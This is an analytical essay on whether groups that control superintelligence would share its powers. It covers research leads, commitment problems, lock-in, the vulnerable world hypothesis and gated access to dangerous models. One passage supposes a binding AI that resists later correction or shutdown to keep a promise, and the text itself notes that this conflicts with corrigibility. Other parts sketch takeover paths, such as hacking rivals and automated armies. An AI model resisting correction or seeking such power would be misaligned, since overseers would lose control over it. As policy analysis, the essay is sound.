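|---|---|---|
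| 15 points a year (now) | 5 points | 4 months |
| 30 points a year | 10 points | 2 months |
| 150 points a year | 50 points | 12 days |

The leader's advantage grows tenfold in one of the two right-hand columns, but in the other it stays the same size and disappears within two weeks if the leader pauses.

The figure of 5 points slightly understates the followers' present gap. Edwards and Emberson measured an average of 8 points, which is a little over six months at the present pace and fits their stricter estimate. At ten times the pace, the same delay would mean a gap of 80 points.

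Nobody knows what 50 points would mean in practice. The index summarises test results, and its makers have no tests for systems so far beyond today's. A laboratory with that advantage might be able to break into every rival's computers, or it might just have a much better product but still no soldiers.

### Why the followers might speed up too

Suppose the speed of each group's research depends only on how good its own AI is. The follower then goes through the same stages as the leader, four months later. When the leader's pace jumps from 15 to 150 points a year, the gap starts to widen by about 11 points a month. After four months it reaches 50 points. By then the follower's AI is good enough for its pace to jump too, and the gap stops growing. The gap therefore grows rapidly for exactly as long as the leader's original lead. If the leader runs into some limit after two months, the gap never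 exceeds about 28 points and the follower closes it.

Followers can do better than this if they learn from the leader. They can hire its staff, read what it publishes and skip approaches that failed. They can also rent its AI. A competitor with an account can use GPT-6.2 Astra to help design its own next model, so OpenAI's progress in automating research also speeds up other people's research. Followers can also train their models on the answers the leader's AI gives, which is called distillation. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests it takes the threat seriously.

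The leader can limit some of these leaks by no longer selling its best model, keeping its results secret and restricting what staff can take with them. It would lose customers and some of the outside help that Grace described, so this would make sense mainly if the model were worth more for research than as a product. Hanson's leaks might therefore be common during ordinary competition and stop when the lead is about to matter most. Followers might also have fewer chips, and one with a tenth of the leader's computing power might never reach the leader's pace even with an equally good model.

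Hanson's point about interdependence would hold for longer. A laboratory with a brilliant AI would still need chips from TSMC, electricity from a power company and permission to operate from a government. Any of the three could demand a share of the gains or withhold what the laboratory needs. The laboratory would escape this dependence only when its machines could build more machines, which is very far off at present.

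### Signs that a decisive lead was forming

The clearest sign would be a widening gap between the leading laboratories' best *internal* models while progress was speeding up. A large gap on one date would mean little, since companies release models at different times and regularly overtake one another. It would be much harder to explain that way a gap that grew over several generations, with the second-placed laboratory taking longer each time to reach the leader's old level. If followers' lags instead fell from months to weeks as the pace rose, that would strongly support Hanson's view.

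An early warning could be that a laboratory stops offering its best model even to trusted customers, or uses far more of its computing power for its own research than for serving users. It might also do either for safety reasons, so an observer would want to know whether the withheld model was being used to improve its successor. Evaluators inside the company could estimate how long a research project takes with and without the model, as METR tried to do for Anthropic.

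How quickly rivals reproduce a new result is also evidence of how long a lead might last. Competitors have usually matched a new AI ability within months of seeing it. If several well-funded laboratories tried for a year to reproduce a result and failed, the leader would probably have an advantage that rivals could not gain through hiring or imitation.

To be decisive, a lead would have to extend beyond AI research. Overruling governments takes weapons, factories, money or the ability to disable other people's computers, and most of these take longer to build up than a better model. Hacking is the exception, because a large advantage could be usable as soon as the model existed, and outsiders might see no sign of it until the leader used it.

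## Whether the people in control would share and keep their promise

If a group gains a decisive lead and its AI obeys it, everyone else's access to transhuman powers depends on what the group wants and whether it still wants the same thing later. For example, a group that plans to release rejuvenation over thirty years could change its mind at any point during that time.

### How little generosity it would take

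Scott Alexander thinks well-off people worry too much about being left behind. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), he points out that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. So, he jokes, even if a few oligarchs captured everything, the reader's worst case is "owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies".

The moon example annoyed some readers, and Alexander restated the argument with figures in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, 1% of the new wealth would equal all of today's wealth. If it grows a millionfold, as it might if people settled the solar system, 0.0001% would. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so he expects the rich to share at least these percentages.

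Of the two American figures, the 2% is better evidence because it is closer to what people give freely, and it would still be more than enough. Governments redistribute the 25% in a country where the recipients can vote, which people under a controlling group might not be able to do. Alexander also warns that people whose jobs disappear early may have a very bad time before the growth arrives, and he regards coups and oligarchy as serious dangers even if nobody is poor.

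If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, as economists often assume, then every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. When someone with 1,000,000 units gives 1 unit to someone who has 1, the recipient gains ln 2, or about 0.69, and the giver loses about 0.000001. The giver therefore gains on balance if they value the recipient's welfare at more than about 1.4 millionths of their own.

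A billionaire already has a million times as much money as a person with $1,000, so we can compare this calculation with how people behave. An extra dollar does about 1/W of good for someone with W dollars, so a billionaire who weighed each poor stranger's welfare at a hundred-thousandth of their own should keep giving until they had only $100 million left. Some do give on that scale, but most don't. Perhaps they care even less than that about strangers, but more likely they don't decide how much to give by adding up other people's welfare. They give to causes they have come across, and stop when they feel they have done their share. The calculation shows only that sharing would be a small sacrifice, so it might still not happen.

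The people in control could also be unkind at little loss to themselves. Even if sharing reduced their satisfaction by only a millionth, a very slight pleasure in other people's dependence could be enough to stop them from sharing. Replies to Alexander on LessWrong often argue that powerful people have some urge to be charitable but also some urge to dominate others, and that a huge gap in power would let them act on both. Some people might live under kind owners and others under cruel ones.

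A ruler who wished to dominate would have more reason to withhold some transhuman powers than others. A vain ruler could make everyone young and lose nothing, because the subjects would live longer and could go on admiring the ruler. Enlarging their minds might make them harder to impress, and giving them a share in command of the superintelligence would end the ruler's dominance.

### Does secure power make people better or worse?

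In 2026 two LessWrong members, Seth Herd and cousin_it, debated how risky it would be to build an AI that obeys one person or a few people. They privately exchanged drafts for about a month, and each revised his case in response to the other's arguments. Herd published the longer version of his case as *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

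cousin_it argued that rulers treat people worse as the gap in power grows. Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so his temperament can't explain the difference. Nor would people be safe because an AI had made their labour unnecessary. The early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, and it drove them off their land. Even a ruler with resources to spare for some favourite creatures might prefer to design new ones.

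Herd replied that nearly all of this cruelty had a purpose. Leopold wanted rubber, the settlers wanted land, and Russian nobles who squeezed their serfs wanted income. A ruler whose machines can produce anything doesn't need to rob anyone. Herd also thinks that many of the deaths under dictators came from ignorance. For example, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A superintelligence would have exposed the scheme. However, historians dispute how far some of the worst famines were deliberate, and cousin_it drew a different lesson from India's famines, which recurred under British rule and ended after independence, when Indians had a government that answered to them.

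Herd's boldest claim is that "secure power probably purifies". He believes that most people wish others more good than harm, and that fear and competition bring out the worst in them. Past rulers who lost power could also lose their lives and families. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and would have centuries to reflect. Herd puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1% to 10% for the people most likely to gain control, and stresses how unsure he is.

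The evidence for this is thin, as Herd says. He learned about Russian serfdom entirely by asking two AI models, and no one has ever held the kind of power he describes. A commenter objected that his examples show powerful people hurting others whenever they gained by it, which is roughly what most people mean by a bad person. Herd answered that there would be nothing left to gain. That is true of rubber and land, but some rulers want worship, obedience or a world that follows their religion. Only other people can provide these, however much the rulers' machines produce.

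Herd accepts that struggles for power favour bad people. The effect could be large. If 1% of people are ruthless, and a ruthless person is twenty times as likely as anyone else to win, the winner will be ruthless about 17% of the time. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* likewise warns that many of the ways power becomes concentrated have bad selection effects. A coup, for example, selects people willing to carry one out.

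Herd thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person. If each of the eleven people in our earlier example had a 5% chance of being horrible, and the chances were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one was. If any member could command the AI alone, a horrible member could do enormous harm. If the AI needed six of the eleven to agree, the others could almost certainly outvote the horrible ones. But people who seize power together have usually chosen one another, so the chances would not be independent.

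Eleven is also far fewer than Forethought would like. It estimates that between ten thousand and a million holders of power would be best for the future, if they differed from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. One reason is that a few unusually devoted altruists could do a lot of good with resources that the others hardly care about. If one person in ten thousand is such an altruist, a group of eleven has about a 0.1% chance of including one, and a group of ten thousand has a 63% chance.

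The two debaters also disagreed about how a ruler would change. Herd expects criticism to reach the ruler, who would then ask the AI whether the critics had a point. To avoid an honest answer, the ruler would have to order the AI to flatter him, and he would remember giving the order. cousin_it expects rulers to insist on a flattering AI from the start. Another reader thought comfort would make the ruler complacent, because people often improve morally only after something goes wrong for them, and nothing need ever go wrong for this ruler.

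Having centuries to reflect helps only if the ruler does nothing irreversible first. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that he sincerely sets out to become wiser, and a 3% chance that he makes that impossible, perhaps by altering his own mind or getting rid of everyone who disagrees. The second would then happen first three times out of four, however long he lives. Herd thinks someone with secure power is unlikely to tie himself down like this, since he would be giving up freedom. But a person can close off options without noticing.

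Though they are debating each other, Herd and cousin_it would both rather nobody built a superintelligence to obey one person or a few. Both also fear rule by several rivals. cousin_it thinks the rulers who spent least on ordinary people would win, and Herd thinks rivalry would bring back the fear that makes rulers cruel. They mainly disagree about whether giving powerful AI to nearly everyone would be even worse.

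### Rulers who no longer need people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: ordinary people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that taxes wages gets back some of what it spends on a school when the pupils grow up and work, but one that lives on taxes from AI companies gets nothing back. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but somebody would have to pay those teachers.

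The name comes from the resource curse, which can leave countries with plentiful oil or minerals poor and badly governed. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse has begun if rich countries' budgets come to depend on AI the way oil states' budgets depend on oil.

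Oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s. Each then had a single autocrat for decades and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109.

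Equatorial Guinea is a difficult case for Alexander. Vaccines and clean water cost a small fraction of $8,000 a person, yet the president's circle kept most of the money. Herd could answer that an autocrat has to pay his guards and allies, while a ruler with an automated army would not. That may be true, but it is hard to believe that paying the guards took all the money the circle kept.

Eibl and Hertog explain Oman's welfare state by arguing that autocrats build such states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the south. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would have this effect under advanced AI. A ruler who has made concessions can return to repression once the danger has passed, surveillance could find nearly every plot, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising.

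Norway shared its oil wealth without any such threat, and its national fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for it to do so. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and kept more of the profits. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since bad government may make a country depend on oil by keeping other industries from growing. If institutions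 matter more than the source of the money, the kind of government a country has when AI replaces its workers could matter more than anything that happens afterwards.

An AI state would depend on people even less than an oil state does, because oil companies need engineers and oil runs out. It could also do without human soldiers. Mass armies may once have given ordinary people some influence, although *Extreme power concentration* notes that researchers still debate how much conscription contributed to democracy.

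### Why people might not believe the promise

Even a ruler who sincerely intends to share may be unable to convince anyone. Economists call this a commitment problem. People do not believe a promise when its maker will later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this idea to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Its taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. Income inequality in England and Wales, measured by the Gini coefficient, fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901.

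In their model, poor people can revolt only in some years, perhaps because they are seldom well organised. In such a year the elite can buy peace by paying them, but the poor know the payments will stop once the danger has passed. Suppose the payment is 10 and a revolt is possible in one year out of five. The poor then get 10 this year but can expect an average of only 2 a year afterwards. If that is too little to prevent a revolt, the elite has to offer the vote, which lets the poor set taxes even in years when they can't revolt.

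In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a more frequent threat of revolt can make democracy less likely. If the poor could revolt almost every year, the elite would have to keep paying them, so the poor could believe its promise even without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the time, built a welfare state.

Elites may also have extended the vote because their values changed, because one faction wanted new supporters, or because the middle class demanded it. Acemoglu and Robinson think all three contributed but that fear of revolution mattered most in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. They corrected the paper's mathematics in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) responded to their new version of its main proposition. The model's general reasoning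 is therefore safer to rely on than the exact point at which its elite gives way.

An elite can also lose when it cannot make a binding promise. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu and Robinson a share of that year's economics prize, shows this with a simple model. For example, suppose that each person can produce 100 by working openly or 60 by working in secret, and that the elite can seize everything people earn openly but only half of what they earn in secret. Nine people in ten are outside the elite. They work in secret and keep 30 each. Each member of the elite gets 370, with 100 from their own work and 270 from other people's. If the elite could commit to taking only 50 from each person outside it, those people would work openly and keep 50, and each member of the elite would get 550.

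Both sides gain from the binding promise because people produce more when they trust it. Once machines did all the work, the controlling group would lose nothing when people hid or gave up, so it would no longer have this reason to want a promise it couldn't break.

A selfish group would then keep its promise only if it feared resistance. Suppose the group would lose 20 units by keeping the promise, and 60 if it broke the promise and people resisted successfully. It would keep the promise only if the chance of successful resistance were at least one in three, since a third of 60 is 20. An automated army could push that chance towards zero. At 1%, the group would keep its promise only if it stood to lose at least 2,000 units from successful resistance.

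Alexander's argument works on the other side of this comparison, because abundance makes some promises much cheaper to keep:

| What the group has promised | Cost to the group | Chance of successful resistance needed, if the loss would be 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Doses of rejuvenation that cost almost nothing to make | 0.02 | 1 in 3,000 |
| A large regular payment | 20 | 1 in 3 |
| A real share in command of the AI | 70 | no chance is high enough |

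The figures are invented, but they show why we could reasonably trust a group's promise to give others youth and distrust its promise to share power. When keeping a promise means giving up only 0.02, a little kindness or vanity could be enough to make the group keep it without a threat. Sharing command means the group loses its ability to overrule everyone else, and growth doesn't make that loss any smaller.

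A promise to share is also easier to believe if the group can deliver everything at once. *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* explains that the commitment problem arises when the elite cannot transfer enough in a single period and the threat against it may fade before it has finished the transfers. The group could take back a treatment that lasts for life only by force, whereas a patient who needs a monthly dose stays dependent on the supplier. To make its promise believable, the group could publish the recipe, if others had the means to make the treatment. It couldn't give the same assurance to someone whose enlarged mind runs on the group's own computers.

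The public also has a commitment problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that reformers can't credibly promise to compensate an elite that steps down, because they will have no reason to pay once the elite has lost power. People who had seized control of a superintelligence might expect prison or worse if they gave it up, so fear could make them cling to power even if they no longer enjoyed it.

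Giving people the vote might not solve the problem this time. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that the elite cannot take the vote back. They argue that it is hard to exclude people once they have the vote and have formed parties, though they acknowledge that coups happen. But as Kulveit warned, a group whose officials and soldiers were all machines could ignore an election, and the vote would then be no more binding than any other promise.

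### An AI that holds its owner to a promise

The group might be able to use its AI to make the promise binding. If it built the AI to deliver rejuvenation to everyone on a fixed timetable and to refuse any later order to stop, delivery would continue even if the group's members changed their minds.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI would make it technically possible to keep such arrangements in place for a very long time. Human institutions drift because their members die, reinterpret the rules and want things for themselves. An AI can store many copies of a detailed description of its goals and compare them. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption in a year, the chance that two fail in the same year is about three in a trillion, and the AI can repair a single bad copy from the other two. If the institution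 also had enough power to defeat every challenge, it could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Copying protects against random errors but not against a mistake in the original, which every copy would share. Before relying on the AI's promise, people would therefore need to check its actual goals, which nobody can yet read reliably from a trained model. They would also need to check that it has no hidden loyalty to its owner, and that the owner doesn't have a second, equally strong AI that made no promise. If a group trained its AI in secret, outsiders couldn't check any of this. They would have to trust the group's word about the AI's promise, just as they had to trust the group's own promise.

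A binding AI also conflicts with safety. Many researchers want AI systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that they let the people responsible for them correct them or shut them down, because a first attempt at giving an AI good goals may well go wrong. A binding AI has to resist such correction, at least where the promise is concerned. If the definition of "everyone" turned out to leave out uploads, or the timetable released a treatment that proved dangerous, the AI would carry on. The group could allow exceptions, but whoever decided when one applied could use it to escape the promise.

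The timing is difficult too. A group has the most reason to bind itself while it still needs allies, but it may not have an AI that can enforce its promise until it no longer needs them. A binding promise would be most likely if several parties already had such AI while each still feared that another might win.

The copies and checks that protect a promise to share would work equally well for a tyrant who ordered the AI never to share. Dictatorships have often weakened when the dictator aged, the heirs quarrelled or the guards changed sides. An AI that enforced the dictator's wishes would have none of these weaknesses, and could go on enforcing them after he died. If he gave the AI permanent instructions in the first week, the improvement that Herd hopes to see in a ruler over the centuries would come too late. This is why lock-in, where an arrangement becomes practically impossible to change,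 is so dangerous.

Well-meaning people can also lock in something terrible. The framers of the United States Constitution needed the southern states to join, so they promised that Congress would not ban the import of slaves before 1808. To make the promise believable, they prohibited any amendment to that clause until the same date. Congress kept the promise for the full twenty years and banned the trade on the first day it could. If nobody had thought to include an end date and an AI had been enforcing the clause, Congress could not have banned the trade.

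## Reasons to share slowly, and conditions on access

A group that wanted to share its powers, and had found a way to commit itself to doing so, would still have to decide when. It might wait because the powers are dangerous, because people need time to test them and get used to them, or because the rich would resent a sudden loss of status. It might also give people access one by one, as each met some condition.

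The safety argument for rationing rejuvenation is weak, but it is much stronger for rationing enlarged minds and command of a superintelligence, because either could help someone design a weapon.

### How the danger grows with the number of holders

Suppose each person who holds a certain power has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with it in any year. If the holders act independently, the chance that n of them cause at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

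| Holders | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 99.995% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | practically certain |

To keep the risk from 100,000 holders to 1% over a century, the yearly risk from each would have to be about one in a billion.

The calculation unrealistically treats all holders alike. Most people would never try to cause a catastrophe, and a few might try every year, so it would help to identify those few. If a background check kept out nine dangerous people in ten, the group could admit ten times as many holders for the same risk. Admitting ten times as many again would require another improvement of the same size.

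Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes a similar argument about inventions in general. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom argues that if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, a few people in any large population would have used such a bomb out of hatred, for extortion, because of a delusion or just to see what happened. He expects that many cities would have been lost.

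His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

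A weapon that is hard to make can still threaten civilisation if it is destructive enough. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, and thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. Transhuman powers could make both tasks easier, because a superintelligence could supply the expertise the team lacks.

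In another of his scenarios, a weapon is dangerous even when few hold it. Only large states have nuclear weapons, but whichever strikes first survives almost unharmed, so each has a reason to attack before the others do, even if none wants a war. Limiting control of superintelligence to a few rivals could produce the same situation.

### Do defences keep up?

Robin Hanson was sceptical that small groups are becoming able to do more and more harm. In "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see any data series showing such a trend. He quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. An arsonist in a wooden city could already kill many people then. Hanson also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons using an index of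 their killing power. The index rises very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon is about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

Hanson's point about support teams is a good one about the past. But an AI workforce could replace those teams, so the lack of a trend before 2018 isn't strong evidence about what one person with a superintelligence could do.

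Defences may improve along with weapons. cousin_it, who argued against rule by a few in the debate with Seth Herd, expects that other people's AI could cure a virus that someone made in a basement, and that police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. This is plausible for many weapons, but people would need an adequate defence against every one. If there were twenty kinds of weapon, and an independent 90% chance of an adequate defence against each, the chance of having adequate defences against all twenty would be about 12%.

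The danger justifies a delay only if waiting makes people safer. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when someone finds an easy way to cause mass destruction and closing when people can afford to protect themselves against it. If no protection is possible, releasing the power after thirty years would be as dangerous as releasing it today. A group that was really worried about engineered viruses could therefore promise to release the power once every country could make a new vaccine within, say, a week, and outsiders could check its progress. If the group talked about the danger for years but built no defences, outsiders would have good reason to suspect another motive.

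### Time to test, adapt and agree

An invention can also do harm nobody intended. Bostrom gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The scientists expected an explosion of 6 megatons, but overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium and got 15. The fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

A rejuvenation treatment could have a hidden flaw, so giving it to everyone in the same week would be reckless. If it killed 1 recipient in 10,000, a trial on 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of seeing no deaths from it. A trial on 30,000 would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Some harms might also take twenty years to appear. A superintelligence might predict them from its knowledge of biology, but people would still need a reason to trust the prediction.

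Waiting for certainty would let many people die, though. About 60 million people die each year, roughly two-thirds of them from causes linked to ageing. If the treatment could prevent those deaths, every extra year of testing would mean about 40 million avoidable deaths. Someone who expects to die within months could sensibly take a treatment that a healthy thirty-year-old should wait for.

Societies would also have to adapt. If nobody aged, pensions and lifetime appointments would need new rules. But pension funds would take decades to run short of money, so governments could change the rules after people had started the treatment, rather than let people die while waiting for reform.

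Enlarged minds raise a harder problem of consent than rejuvenation drugs do, because nobody can decide alone whether to live among minds a thousand times more capable than their own. People who stayed as they are might have to live under laws they couldn't understand, written by neighbours they couldn't outvote or outargue. This is a reason to make a public decision before the first large enlargements, and that could easily take years.

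### Sparing the wealthy

Scott Alexander raises another possible reason to share slowly in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He imagines benevolent superintelligences that rule over people and gradually end inequality. They might make everyone equal at once, or might first give the wealthy "a generation or two" to enjoy their status, so that they don't feel robbed.

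He isn't optimistic that this will happen. AI companies would have to tell their systems to follow the systems' own moral judgment, but each company would rather have its AI obey the company, and each government would rather have it obey the government. Even a selfless company might want an off switch in case it had got the AI's morals wrong.

Delay has eased the rich through a large change before, and did much more for them than for the people it was supposed to prepare. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it paid the owners £20 million. It also made most of the freed people keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", largely without wages, for a planned period of up to six years. Supporters said this would prepare them for freedom. Antigua's legislature skipped the apprenticeship and freed everyone in 1834, and the disorder that planters elsewhere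 had predicted did not follow. The workers there had little spare land to move to, so most stayed on the estates. The other colonies gave up apprenticeship in 1838.

The owners got these terms because they had influence in Parliament. The wealthy would have no comparable influence over a superintelligence that could overrule them, so a delay would be only a kindness to them. The delay needn't affect access to treatments, because the superintelligences could make everyone young at once and let the rich keep their larger fortunes for another thirty years. If rejuvenation were also delayed by thirty years, about 1.2 billion people would die to preserve the wealthy's sense of being special.

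### What outsiders might have to prove

The LessWrong commenter who thought slow diffusion could happen only by design also imagined the conditions a small ruling group might set for access. Outsiders might have to show ethical maturity and practical competence, submit to brainwashing until they adored the rulers, or adopt the beliefs that once marked the rulers as an odd subculture.

Competence is the easiest of these to test. An examiner can watch a student pilot land a plane, and the student can see what went wrong, but nobody has a comparable test of ethical maturity.

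The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued since 2008 that making people cleverer without making them morally better would be dangerous. Human moral feelings developed in small groups, they write, and we care too little about strangers and the distant future now that we have modern weapons. It is also easier to harm than to help. Most drivers could kill several people this afternoon, for example, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. Persson and Savulescu want research into drugs or other biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and have suggested that safe ones, if they ever exist, should perhaps be compulsory.

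The bioethicist John Harris objected that people deserve no credit for doing right if they can't do wrong. He also thought much wrongdoing comes from false beliefs and bad reasoning, which better thinking could correct. Another critic, Robert Sparrow, worried that if scientists could identify some people as reliably more moral than others, those people would seem to have a claim to rule. He also feared that even a bogus science of moral improvement could give authoritarians an excuse to exclude whomever they liked.

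A real test would make mistakes too. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the test correctly classifies 99% of dangerous people and 99% of harmless people. If all eight billion people took it, about 8,000 dangerous people would pass and about 80 million harmless people would fail, so roughly 99% of those turned away would be harmless. Retakes would give harmless people another chance, but they would also let about half of the dangerous people pass within 69 independent attempts.

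The rulers would also have to define maturity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay about what a superintelligence should aim for, Yudkowsky (2004) rejected giving more say to people whom the programmers consider wise and kind, calling it "taking over the world by proxy". He imagined advising al-Qaeda members who are building a superintelligence and fear making a terrible mistake. He argued that we can't tell them to adopt our values, since they would tell us to adopt theirs, and that we should follow whatever general advice we would want them to follow.

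A maturity test can be checked by asking whether its designers would accept it if their worst enemies ran it. They would probably accept a flying test, but would hardly accept one in which the examiner decides whether an answer shows enough wisdom. Mississippi's voting law once let officials ask applicants to interpret a passage of the state constitution and judge their answers. The wording applied to everyone, but officials used it mainly to keep Black people from voting.

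For a test to be fair, the rulers would also have to take it, and lose their own access if they failed. It would have to be possible to pass while still wanting the rulers gone, which indoctrination is meant to prevent. Education does shape beliefs, but good schools regularly produce graduates who reject what their teachers told them.

Engineered devotion fails this check completely. The devotees might say they were glad of the change, but they would say so whatever the rulers had made them believe, so their gladness would not be evidence that the change was good for them. Requiring devotion also doesn't explain a slow release, since rulers could impose it quickly.

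Requiring shared beliefs is milder and has a long history. From 1673 to 1828, English law required holders of public office to take communion in the Church of England. Some Protestants outside that church took it once to qualify, then went back to their own chapels. Officials could check only what people did, so these Protestants kept their beliefs. A superintelligence might be able to check the beliefs themselves, so pretending would no longer work. The requirement would then gradually remove disagreement among people with power, including about whether the requirement made sense.

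### Restricted AI models in 2026

AI companies already give some customers access to dangerous abilities that they withhold from others. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety rules. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests. According to Axios, OpenAI planned to limit the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic similarly offers Fable to everyone and Mythos to approved organisations.

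In both cases, the company decides who qualifies. Private companies can generally choose their customers, so a rejected applicant has no general right to appeal to anyone outside the company. The companies at least base their restrictions on what a customer might do with the model, not on what the customer believes. But they write the rules and judge the applications for a product they sell, and neither voters nor courts chose them to do so.

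OpenAI quickly widened access to Astra itself from a limited set of organisations to paying ChatGPT users. Access to the restricted abilities has changed more slowly. OpenAI said it planned to widen that access and loosen some safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, and Anthropic kept its two forms from version 5 in June to version 5.2 later in the year.

A temporary restriction can be useful if defenders get the abilities first and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities. They may have little time, because open-weight models trail the leading models by months. Bostrom proposed a similar arrangement for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order so that customers didn't need their own machines. Customers would get what they need for ordinary work, but the companies would keep control of the machines and could refuse dangerous orders.

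### Open access with a guard

A group could instead give everyone access at once and use a guard to block attempts to cause harm. In the earlier example, a guard that stopped 99% of attempts would reduce the risk from 100,000 holders to that from 1,000 without a guard. If it stopped all but one attempt in 100,000, the yearly risk would fall to about 0.01%.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described such a guard, the Sysop (short for system operator). It would be a benevolent superintelligence that ran the solar system roughly as an operating system runs a computer. People could do what they liked with the matter they owned, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy. He wanted to show that a guard could have unlimited power and still leave people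 alone almost all the time.

He preferred one guard to many independent communities, each run by its own superintelligence. Most of these superintelligences might be peaceful, but he compared creating one after another to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If 1 in 52 were an aggressor, the chance of having created at least one would pass 50% with the thirty-sixth. Perfect defences would stop the aggressor, but a cruel ruler could then torture trillions of artificial minds and nobody could break in to help them.

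Yudkowsky thought that a singularity could favor the rich only if it were slow and involved no friendly superintelligence. A friendly superintelligence with advanced manufacturing, which he called the Sysop, wouldn't care how much money anyone had. In his scenario, it would offer every living person the choice of becoming an upload or staying on Earth, so nobody would have to wait for access.

The Sysop resembles the "God Machine" in a thought experiment that Persson and Savulescu later used to answer Harris. The God Machine watches everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind whenever they are about to do something gravely wrong. The Sysop would leave the intention alone and block the act, so people would know that something had stopped them and could argue about whether it should have. That seems much less objectionable, though both machines would have to watch nearly everything.

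The value of such surveillance depends on how great the danger is. A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes Bostrom as saying that the strength of the case for worldwide surveillance roughly matches the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. People who share Hanson's doubts about the hypothesis should therefore want much less surveillance.

The designers of the guard, or Sysop, would also have to define harm. A laser aimed at a house is an easy case, but the guard would also have to judge harder ones, such as a brilliant fraud, a persuasive cult or a parent who refuses to let a child have an enlarged mind. As with any limits built into an AI, whoever wrote the definition would have much of the control, and nobody could overrule the guard afterwards.

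In 2001 Yudkowsky said that the programmers shouldn't decide whether there would be a Sysop, and in 2004 he proposed a way for humanity to decide. The superintelligence would work out people's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would consider what he would choose if he knew. The superintelligence would do something similar for all of humanity, and act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

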